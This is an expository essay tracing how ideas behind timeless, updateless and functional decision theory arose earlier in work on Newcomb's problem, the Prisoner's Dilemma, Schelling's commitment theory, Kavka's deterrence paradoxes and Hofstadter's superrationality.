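# Superrationality, Dispositions and Readable Programs: The Precursors of AI-Safety Decision Theory

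## The Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the theories built on them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory covers cases where the result also depends on other agents' choices. From about 2008, writers around the web forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, developed three decision theories called timeless, updateless and functional. An agent following any of them can cooperate with a copy of itself where the standard answer is to betray it, and can turn down a sure thousand dollars because a good predictor would have foreseen its choice.

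Neither result was new. Between 1960 and 2006, game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists had reached one or both of them. Some reasoned from the symmetry between two players. Others considered agents who have visible dispositions, keep to a plan, or act for the sake of things their acts do not cause. Still others replaced the players with programs that read each other's source code. Most of this work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma or Newcomb's problem.

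### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players who cannot make a binding agreement each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives your payoff first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets you more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and choosing it for that reason is called dominance reasoning. The other player faces the same payoffs. If you both reason this way, you get 1 each, whereas you would have got 3 each by cooperating.

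Other payoffs produce the same dilemma as long as lone defection beats mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and mutual defection beats lone cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that, for the argument to work, each player needs to know only their own payoffs and doesn't have to believe that the other is rational.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own move. If both players cooperate, either one gains 2 by switching to defection. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains 1 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone loses 1.

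Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950 because they doubted that an equilibrium of this kind is the natural solution of a game. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, the mathematician after whom the equilibrium takes its name, replied in comments that Flood printed in his report. A hundred rounds, he observed, make a different game, and the result did not show that defection would be irrational in a single round. His point matters for everything that follows. When play repeats, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection later on, and self-interest has an ordinary reason to cooperate. The hard case is the one-shot game, where there is no later. (The prisoners came from another mathematician, Albert Tucker, who wanted a story for an audience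 of psychologists.)

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the second puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). You know the setup, including that a reliable predictor has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would one-box.

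| | Million is in the box | Box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dominance reasoning favours taking both boxes, since whatever the opaque box holds, the two together contain $1,000 more. Yet nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box gets $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000.

The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and pick the act with the highest total, its expected value. Newcomb's problem forces the question of which probability to use. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, in other words how likely the million would be if you learned that you had acted that way. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the sums are:

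- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, the act that would be the best news.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. The predictor has already finished, so your choice cannot change what is in the box. The probability *p* that the million is there is therefore the same whichever act you are considering. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*. The predictor's accuracy, on which the evidential calculation depended, does not affect this comparison.

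Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) gave the classic statement of the split between evidential and causal decision theory, building on a suggestion the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had made in a 1972 letter. Gibbard and Harper argued that a person making a decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. They replaced the conditional probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would be so." They wrote *V* for the evidential quantity, which measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and *U* for the causal one, which measures how well the act serves the agent's ends. They held that the agent should maximize *U*.

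The best argument for the causal side is a case in which choosing an act because it would be good news looks foolish. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000, to match the stakes in Newcomb's problem. An agent who follows the evidential rule abstains, since smoking would be evidence of the lesion. She gives up the $1,000 without changing her chance of having the lesion. Some evidential theorists answer with the "tickle defence". They argue that the agent can already feel the urge to smoke, so the act gives her no further evidence of the lesion and she may as well smoke. But Yudkowsky (2010) notes in *Timeless Decision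 Theory* that the defence's own proponents think it leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

People have never agreed on how to answer Newcomb's problem. Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

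### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, set out to show that Newcomb's problem can't be dismissed just because nobody has met its predictor. He began by restating the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's money. Two separated prisoners may each take or leave $1,000, and taking it counts as defecting (Lewis calls it "ratting"). Each may also get $1 million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it. He gets it if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own $1,000.

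Newcomb's problem shares the first two features and differs only in the third, which is that I get my million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis argued in steps that this difference doesn't matter. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* support one. The best such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of me in a replica of my predicament to see what it does. The most available replica is you, my fellow prisoner, because you are in the same position.

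Lewis argued that you need not be a good replica of me, and he calculated how poor a replica would do. Let *A* be my degree of belief that the process gets me right if I take the thousand, *B* my degree of belief that it gets me right if I leave it, and *r* the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Measured in millions, leaving the thousand has an evidential expected value of *B*, and taking it has (1 − *A*) + *r*. Leaving it has the higher expected value when *A* + *B* is greater than 1 + *r*, or equivalently when the average of *A* and *B* is greater than (1 + *r*)/2. For these sums the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

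The threshold depends heavily on the stakes, as Lewis acknowledged. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, and a probability *q* that the other player makes the same choice as I do, cooperating has an evidential value of 3*q* and defecting has 5 − 4*q*. Cooperation wins only if *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Two strangers might well fall short of that, in which case evidential and causal theorists agree that both should defect.

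Lewis concluded that if the players are alike enough, whoever takes one box in Newcomb's problem should also cooperate, and whoever takes both should defect. This equivalence doesn't settle which answer is right. Lewis favored taking both boxes and defecting, however alike the players were and however sure they were of deciding alike, because a player's choice does not affect whether the other rats on him. The philosopher John Leslie reached the opposite answer from a similar case. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe whose two halves contain exact doubles. If a person throws a stone in one half, the double throws one in the other, so the person can get a bird killed there by throwing properly here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it is just as good as causing for getting things done. Lewis would have accepted that the doubles act alike but denied that this makes quasi-causing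 as good as causing.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so clever, they don't have the million. Gibbard and Harper replied that when a good predictor pays people for being predictably irrational, irrational people get rich, so their money is not evidence that they chose rationally. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) agreed with this reply but concluded, with regret, that one-boxers were not bound to accept it.

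In his argument, the predictor announces that from now on he will leave the million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational *by the evidential standard*. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxers can expect a million and two-boxers cannot, which makes one-boxing rational by that standard. If it is two-boxing, the same reasoning makes two-boxing rational. If the two choices are tied, he never leaves a million, so taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, and the choices are not tied. Since every case leads to a contradiction, no predictor can openly reward evidential irrationality, though Newcomb's predictor openly rewards the causal kind. A two-boxer can therefore go on believing that the riches were reserved for the irrational, and a one-boxer can go on denying that this makes sense. Lewis called it a standoff, and Adam Bales defends much the same verdict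 in *Richness and rationality* (2018).

Gallow (2021) argues in *Riches and Rationality* that a two-boxer can accept that rational choice goes with long-run riches, provided one counts the wealth an agent creates rather than the wealth she ends up with. *Two-boxing is irrational* takes the other side and asks what a two-boxer can be aiming at once she knows that she will take both boxes. According to the paper, she can only be aiming to get more than she *would* have got by taking one box, and that aim could not justify her choice.

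Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem is rigged. They concede that one can design a problem to favour any theory, such as one where a predictor enriches only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But that predictor rewards a way of deciding, while Newcomb's rewards the act it foresees, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, identifies the premise their case depends on: that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent who has it. A causal theorist need not accept this premise, since they assess the single act, with the boxes already filled. It is hard to see how comparing winnings could decide between the two standards, because they disagree about which winnings are relevant.

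### The three later theories

Yudkowsky sketched **timeless decision theory** on LessWrong in 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and set it out at length in his 2010 paper. The agent regards its decision as the output of an abstract computation, and chooses as though it controlled that output wherever the computation runs, including inside a twin or a predictor's model of the agent. It therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In cases like the smoking lesion, where nothing else runs the computation, it chooses as a causal decision theorist would.

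**Updateless decision theory** comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who described it on LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name came later. The agent picks the best policy, a rule that fixes what to do for every possible observation, and follows it, rather than choosing the best act given what it has observed. In McAllister's notation (*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, 2011), the agent finds the mapping *f* from inputs to outputs that maximizes EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*). Here M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of the course of events *E* if the agent implements *f*, and U(*E*) is how good those events are. On receiving an input *X*, the agent returns *f*(*X*). Such an agent leaves the thousand even in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and it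 can see the million.

**Functional decision theory** is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares presented to academic philosophers in 2017. The agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, assuming that anything else computing that function would give the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum though neither affects the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence".

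All three theories depend on a fact that causal decision theorists already accept. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself to taking one box before the predictor looks at her will do so, because binding herself then causes the million to be there. (As Yudkowsky points out, she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because that would not affect the lesion.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes how she can also agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition, detectable by a predictor, to take one box. She still maintains that taking only one box once the contents are fixed is a mistake that costs $1,000, so she recommends becoming the sort of person who makes that mistake. Most authors before the three theories found this position unstable, but they disagreed about how to resolve it. The question was whether a rational agent may choose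 an act that is worse, taken alone, because of what kind of agent would choose it.

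## Commitment, threats and useful irrationality in bargaining theory

The economist Thomas Schelling had already built a theory of bargaining around the kind of advance binding that causal decision theorists accept in Newcomb's problem. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's founding book on game theory, which he hadn't read. He set it out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He found that a bargainer can often do better by giving up some of his options, provided the other side can see that he has.

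In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale, and both know this. The buyer announces that he won't go above $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than go without the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He therefore won't go above $16,000, and a seller who sees the bet can only accept that price or lose the sale.

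Schelling pointed out that the seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. To prevent this, the buyer might bet with so many people that gathering them all would cost too much.

### Commitments, threats and promises

A **commitment**, in Schelling's sense, is a voluntary and irreversible surrender of freedom of choice. The simplest kind fixes what you will do whatever happens, which gives you the advantage of moving first even if the rules have both players move at the same time.

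When you make a **threat**, you declare that if someone does a certain thing, you will respond in a way that you would by then prefer not to. Schelling distinguished this from a warning, which only tells someone what you would want to do anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. You don't want to carry out a threat either before or after it fails, so the other person will believe it only if something would make you follow through. You might stake your reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, hand the decision to an agent who is paid to punish, or put yourself in a position where you have no other choice. The terms also have to be precise, because once a threat has failed, both sides would like to find a loophole.

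Luce and Raiffa, whose *Games and Decisions* was a standard textbook, thought a threat plausible only if it would hurt the threatened person more than the threatener. Schelling disagreed, arguing that a threat works if the threatened person believes it and would rather give way than have it carried out. He quoted an account of the Bhats and Charans of western India, revered bards who carried bullion through country where a strong escort would not have been enough. If robbers approached, the bard threatened to gash himself and finally to stab himself through the heart, and the robbers usually backed off for fear of bearing the guilt for his death. Schelling did allow that relative harm becomes important if people make mistakes, since anyone who might end up carrying out a threat by accident must consider how much that would hurt him.

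A **promise** is a commitment to the other party, and a bargain needs one whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because nobody will lend to a firm they can't sue. A kidnapper who wants to release his victim may be unable to, because the victim has no comparable way to make a binding promise to stay silent.

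One of Schelling's examples of a promise has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose also that each player can sign a contract to pay a fine of more than 2 for defecting. A player who has signed gets less than 3 by defecting against a cooperator and less than 0 by defecting against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. If the players move in turn, only the second needs to be able to promise. She commits to cooperating if the first player does, and he then expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Schelling's way out of the dilemma was therefore an enforceable promise, which the standard one-shot game excludes by assumption.

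### Throwing away the steering wheel

Commitment has a dramatic effect in the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table again gives your payoff first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **You go straight** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

Neither choice dominates. If the other driver swerves, you do better by going straight (5 against 3), and if he goes straight, you do better by swerving (1 against −10). In each of the two Nash equilibria where neither driver randomizes, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

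The other driver's best choice depends on how likely he thinks you are to swerve. If that probability is *p*, swerving gives him 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and going straight gives him 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 10. He should go straight only if *p* is above 11/13, or about 85%.

Now suppose you pull off your steering wheel and throw it out of the window where he can see it. Your car can only go straight, so *p* is 0. He compares 1 with −10 and swerves, and you get 5. You have gained by destroying your ability to avoid a crash. Schelling's own driver does the same by speeding up until he can no longer stop. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident, since a committed bargainer leaves that chance to the other party.

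A large enough bet could commit you to going straight, just as removing the steering wheel does. Suppose you agree to forfeit a sum if you swerve. If the other driver goes straight, you'll still swerve unless the forfeit is more than 11, the difference between your payoffs for swerving (1) and crashing (−10). With a smaller forfeit, he can safely go straight, and you'll lose the forfeit as well as having to swerve. Schelling made the general point with his own payoff tables, and noted that a player may be unable to make a threat simply because he can't arrange a severe enough penalty for himself.

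Suppose both drivers decide at the same moment whether to throw out their steering wheels, and both would swerve if neither did. If both throw out their wheels, they crash and get −10 each. If only one does, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they get 3 each. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the decision whether to throw out the wheel is itself a game of Chicken, played a little earlier. If *q* is the probability that the other driver throws out his wheel, throwing out yours has an expected payoff of 5 − 15*q* and keeping it has an expected payoff of 3 − 2*q*. Throwing it out is better only if *q* is less than 2/13, or about 15%.

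Schelling described the same danger with bargainers who make binding offers by post. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. This risk is a reason not to commit, but a weaker one for someone known to be unable to receive messages, since the other side's commitment can't deter him.

### The advantages of seeming mad

Schelling observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Drivers, bards and house buyers have to commit themselves to acting against their interests, but a madman may not need to. A person who can't understand a threat, or who can't be trusted to act on it, is hard to coerce. Schelling had heard that inmates of mental hospitals often seem to cultivate attitudes that protect them from discipline and help them coerce others. "It may be perfectly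 rational to wish oneself not altogether rational," he wrote. He wanted to make this less mysterious, so he counted a person's hearing aid, the reliability of the mail and the good sense of his agents as parts of his rationality. A man could avoid extortion equally well by drugging his brain or by breaking the hand he signs cheques with.

Daniel Ellsberg covered the same ground in a series of public lectures in Boston in March 1959 called "The Art of Coercion". *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a reprint of one of them, sets out a game in which a victim resists or complies and the threatener then punishes or accepts. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threat is implausible from the start. But it can work without being certain. If a victim would lose 10 by complying and 100 by being punished, he should comply if he thinks the chance of punishment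 is above 10%. Ellsberg listed four ways to raise that chance in the victim's mind. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that one can also *be* irrational, and gave Hitler as his example. He devoted another lecture to "The Political Uses of Madness".

Schelling remarked that a threatener might feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself, but that this option is probably most available to "the truly revengeful". The economist Robert Frank developed a similar idea into a theory of the emotions in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*. He argued that emotions can benefit the people who have them, even though the acts they prompt often leave those people worse off. An angry person will retaliate even when it hurts him, and a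 person who feels guilt will keep a bargain he could gain by breaking. People who recognize these tendencies will avoid cheating the first and seek out the second as a partner. This requires the emotions to be hard to fake, and Frank argued that blushes, voices and facial expressions are partly outside voluntary control. People who merely calculated that anger or honesty would benefit them could not produce the signs reliably.

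### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

A threat that works only if it is sincere raises a further problem, because the threatener has to intend something he would have good reason not to do. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Bluffing is too risky because leaks or spies would probably expose it. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and would be wrong. But the intention to retaliate will very likely prevent the attack, in which case nobody gets hurt.

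Kavka drew three moral paradoxes from the case. It can be right to form an intention to do something that would be wrong to do. A rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, although a vengeful one can. It may therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself.

The second paradox depends on a claim about what an intention is. To intend an act rationally, Kavka argued, you must be disposed to do it because of your reasons for doing *it*. In the nuclear case there are some reasons to retaliate, such as punishing the leaders who ordered the attack, but the moral reasons against it are conclusive. The case for having the intention is that it deters the attack, and that is no reason to retaliate once deterrence has failed. Gritting your teeth and pledging to retaliate won't change the balance. (Kavka later isolated this difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), where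 a billionaire offers to pay for an intention alone.)

The argument works equally well without moral considerations. A small country may deter a larger one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. This disposition is rational in one sense, because having it serves the country's ends. But it is a disposition to act against the country's own judgment of the balance of reasons, and Kavka held that this makes it irrational in an equally important sense. He traced the conflict to the fact that a deliberately formed intention is both the end of one act, forming the intention, and the beginning of another, carrying it out, and one of these acts can be worth doing when the other isn't.

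Bargaining theorists had suggested that a defender whose threats nobody believes could hand the decision to a vengeful person or an automatic machine. Kavka added that the defender could hand it to his own future self. If he can't simply decide to be vengeful, he can start a process, such as a programme of re-education, that he hopes will make him so. Kavka argued that the defender can do this as well as bluff, and that even if it would probably fail, a small extra chance of preventing a large enough disaster makes the attempt worthwhile.

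Philosophers disagreed about whether one may judge the intention and the act separately. According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Kavka and Lewis treated the use of nuclear weapons and the threat to use them as independent questions, while Dworkin and David Gauthier held that if the threat is legitimate (or, for Gauthier, rational), carrying it out needs no further justification.

### Parfit and the armed robber

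The philosopher Derek Parfit took the other side with a case that he named after Schelling and first gave in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* tells it as follows. A robber says that he will start killing my children unless I unlock my safe. It would be irrational to ignore him, but even if I give in, he may kill us all to reduce his chance of being caught. It is therefore rational for me to take a drug that makes me very irrational for a short time. The robber will see that threatening me is pointless, and he will also have less reason to kill us, since I'm in no state to call the police.

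While the drug lasts, I beat my children because I love them and burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. Parfit concluded that these acts are irrational, even though it was rational to make myself into someone who would do them. Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour is what convinces the robber, so it benefits me and is rational on any view. Parfit then changed the case so that the robber watches me take the drug and already knows what it does. Now the burning and beating achieve nothing, but the state that produces them still protects me. The change meets Gauthier's objection, because any benefit now comes from being in the state and none comes from acting on it. (Parfit used other threats against Gauthier's own theory of rational dispositions.)

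### Outside devices and bare resolve

Orthodox decision theory can justify the driver's throwing out his steering wheel. It is the best act available at the time, and he has no choice left to make afterwards. The buyer's bet leaves him a choice but changes what each option costs. The drug and the re-education programme change the agent, so they may lead to irrational acts later, but choosing either is an ordinary act that one can justify by its effects. The emotions in Frank's account also work causally, although nobody has to choose them.

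A driver might instead keep his wheel and merely resolve to go straight, because a driver who would do so wins. If the other car keeps coming, he must choose between swerving for a payoff of 1 and crashing for −10. His resolve hasn't changed either payoff, so on the orthodox view a rational driver swerves. An opponent who knows he is rational can predict this and will ignore the resolve. Newcomb's problem allows the same two kinds of commitment. You can bind yourself with an outside device before the prediction, or you can rely on reasoning alone to leave the $1,000 afterwards, when nothing stops you from taking it. Timeless and updateless decision theory are attempts to show that an agent can commit in the second way and still be rational.

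### The 2009 exchange on moving "logically first"

If an agent can commit itself by reasoning alone, Schelling's race to commit arises again, without any physical act such as throwing away a steering wheel. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai encountered this problem in August 2009, in a LessWrong discussion of timeless decision theory. If one agent predicts another's choice by simulating it, the simulator responds to that choice as a fixed fact. The simulator therefore moves "logically second", even if both agents act at the same instant. In Chicken, this is the losing position. A crude program that always goes straight gets a payoff of 5 against a sophisticated opponent who foresees this and swerves.

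Dai worried that the theory would therefore produce "stupid winners", agents who come out ahead because they have too little computing power to simulate anyone. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, since it can always use less. Dai replied that using less might not help, because the opponent might reason the same way and also use less, or might distrust an agent it could not simulate. Another participant pointed out that moving second isn't always bad, and Dai gave rock-paper-scissors as an example. In Chicken, though, both agents want to go first. Yudkowsky took this as a strong sign that neither would, and that no fixed logical order settles the matter. He suggested that the answer might involve randomizing, as in games with simultaneous moves, but said he had not done anything with the idea.

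He also proposed that an agent should refuse to respond to most threats, because responding gives others a reason to make them. It should respond only to offers that it wants others to have a reason to make. If someone has irrevocably decided to destroy the universe unless you pay a ransom, you should have decided in advance not to pay, even if you die with them. If they offer to trade silver for gold at a rate that benefits you both, you should have decided in advance to accept.

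Schelling had described much the same defence. Being too obstinate to heed a threat can deter people from making it, and genuine obstinacy works best. But he added that if the threatener commits himself anyway, both sides lose. Yudkowsky's agent, which is obstinate by policy rather than temperament, faces the same risk. It also needs to distinguish threats from offers, which can be hard. Schelling found the exact difference between a threat and a promise hard to state, and gave a game in which a player can get his way only by making both at once. Yudkowsky left open whether the policy would deter everyone. He thought beings whom evolution had made crazy enough might succeed in moving logically first, by throwing out the steering wheel without caring what their opponent had decided.

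## Superrationality and the argument from symmetry

Schelling's bargainers get what they want by changing the game, or themselves, before they choose, whereas the argument from symmetry leaves the players, their options and their payoffs unchanged. Its defenders hold that two rational players in the same position will make the same decision, so each only has to ask which decision would be better if both made it.

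### Rapoport and Davis

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport made the argument in his 1966 book *Two-Person Game Theory*. As Howard (1988) restates it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, both players are completely rational and know everything about the situation, including each other's rationality. You can therefore think of the other player as someone very like you in exactly your position. Whatever you decide, he will decide too, just as two good students who do the same sum get the same answer. With Howard's payoffs, you each get 1 if you both defect and 2 if you both cooperate, so you should cooperate.

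Rapoport did not pursue the point, and Howard notes that Rapoport later preferred a different solution, in which players choose rules for responding to each other's choices. In 1966 Rapoport concluded that either "rational" has no clear meaning in such games, or the meaning that works in games of pure conflict leads to paradox in them. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended the argument at greater length in 1977 and returned to it in 1985. According to Reiner's *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis claimed that cooperation is the rational choice under certain conditions.

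Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and gave two others like it. In one, which comes from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, a Calvinist abstains from sin in order to have been saved already. In the other, a citizen votes in an election that one vote almost certainly won't decide, because if he votes, many people with similar leanings will have voted too. Much of the later dispute is about whether a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma resembles the Calvinist, who seems confused, or the two students, who don't.

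### Hofstadter's version

The best-known version of the argument comes from the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, who published it in his *Scientific American* column in June 1983 and reprinted it, with second thoughts, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). In his game, each of twenty players chooses once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counts against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, both players get $3 if they both cooperate and $1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player therefore gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.

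1. All the players face the same problem, all decide by reasoning alone, and all know this about one another.
2. A valid argument is valid for everyone. If reasoning settles what one player should do, it settles the same thing for the rest.
3. So either all the players will cooperate or all will defect.
4. Each player prefers the $57 from universal cooperation to the $19 from universal defection.
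5. So each player should cooperate.

Many people took this for a belief in telepathy. Hofstadter answered with the example of a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects herself, she changes her mind about what the boy has written, but she doesn't think his answer has changed. The same goes for a player whose opponents have already sealed their choices in envelopes in front of her. When she works out that she should cooperate, she learns what the same reasoning led the others to write.

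A player who expects the others to cooperate and then defects is, in Hofstadter's analogy, like a music lover who has to miss one of two concerts and hopes that his friend Jane will go to it and tell him about it. He values Jane's opinion because she has exactly his taste, but that means she will want to go to the same concert as he does. Likewise, the player's only reason to expect the others to cooperate is that they think as she does, and in that case they will defect if she does.

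The players must be rational, and each must also count on the others being rational, on their counting on it in turn, and so on. Hofstadter called such reasoners **superrational** and defined them recursively as thinkers who include in their calculations the fact that they are in a group of superrational thinkers. He thought they could avoid the infinite regress by noticing that their situation is symmetric and asking which choice is better if everyone makes it.

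The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 5. The first three steps show that the players will agree, but not what they will agree on. If dominance reasoning is valid, they will all defect, and step 3 will still be true. Step 4 then compares two unanimous outcomes as though both were available, when reasoning may already have ruled one out. Hofstadter saw that his solution was circular, and at first he thought the circularity was harmless. In a postscript he was less sure. He compared his belief in superrationality to the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently regard as either true or false, and wondered whether cooperation in the one-shot game might need a new axiom, like the parallel postulate in geometry. This conceded a lot, because he had argued earlier that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker.

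### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends before he wrote the column. He sent them a letter asking each to telephone him with a choice of C or D and a reason. The letter told them to get as much money as they could for themselves, without caring whether they beat the others, and not to consult anyone. *Scientific American* supplied the money.

| | Players | Each received |
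|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 6 | $15 |
| Defected | 14 | $43 |
| *If all had cooperated* | 20 | $57 |
| *If all had defected* | 20 | $19 |

A cooperator got $3 from each of the five other cooperators. A defector got $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the thirteen other defectors. Both sides can find support in these figures. Each defector got $14 less than if everyone had cooperated, but a cooperator who had switched while everyone else chose the same would have got $39 instead of $15.

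Most of the defectors Hofstadter quoted gave some form of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to pressing one of two buttons when one always pays more. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost a night's sleep over it, but he couldn't justify cooperating because he thought nothing he did would affect anyone else. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, known for showing that cooperation does well in repeated play, defected without a qualm. Martin Gardner, who had written about Newcomb's problem for the same magazine, felt caught in the same kind of circular reasoning and defected "with a sigh of regret".

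The cooperators also disappointed Hofstadter, because he thought they had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled, like the buyer of the Brooklyn Bridge, than swindle someone else. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. None of the three used the symmetry argument. Dennett and Brenner evidently cared about something besides the money, so the dollar payoffs don't fully describe the game they were playing.

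Scott Buresh, a defector, came closest to the symmetry argument. He assumed that everyone else was going through the same mental process. He found himself wanting to cooperate about a third of the time, so he correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that a defector in such a group would earn about three times as much as a cooperator, so he defected. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had modeled the others' minds on his own until the last step, then forgotten that they could take that step too.

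Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate. His letter was a weak test of the argument, since it went to a handful of friends and told them that they were all bright, but not that they would all decide by reasoning alone. He later wished he had included a paragraph saying that they would. Still, the replies show that clever people with the same instructions may not reach the same answer. Dorothy Denning defected and her husband Peter cooperated, the reverse of what Hofstadter had predicted.

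### The Platonia dilemma

Superrational players do not always act alike. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies within 48 hours, provided that only one of them does. The thinkers may not try to find or contact one another, and the winner may not share the prize. Nobody wins if all twenty reply or if none does, so their best hope is for each to decide at random, with the same odds of replying.

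Suppose each player replies with probability *p*. The chance that a particular player replies and the other nineteen don't is *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹. Any of the twenty could be that player, so the chance of exactly one reply is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹. Its derivative is 20(1 − *p*)¹⁸(1 − 20*p*), which is positive when *p* is below 1/20 and negative when it is above, so the chance is greatest at 1/20. Each player can do this by rolling a twenty-sided die and replying only if one chosen face comes up. The chance of exactly one reply is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, and each player's own chance of winning is just under 2%. With *N* players the best value of *p* is 1/*N*, and as *N* grows the chance of exactly one reply falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37%.

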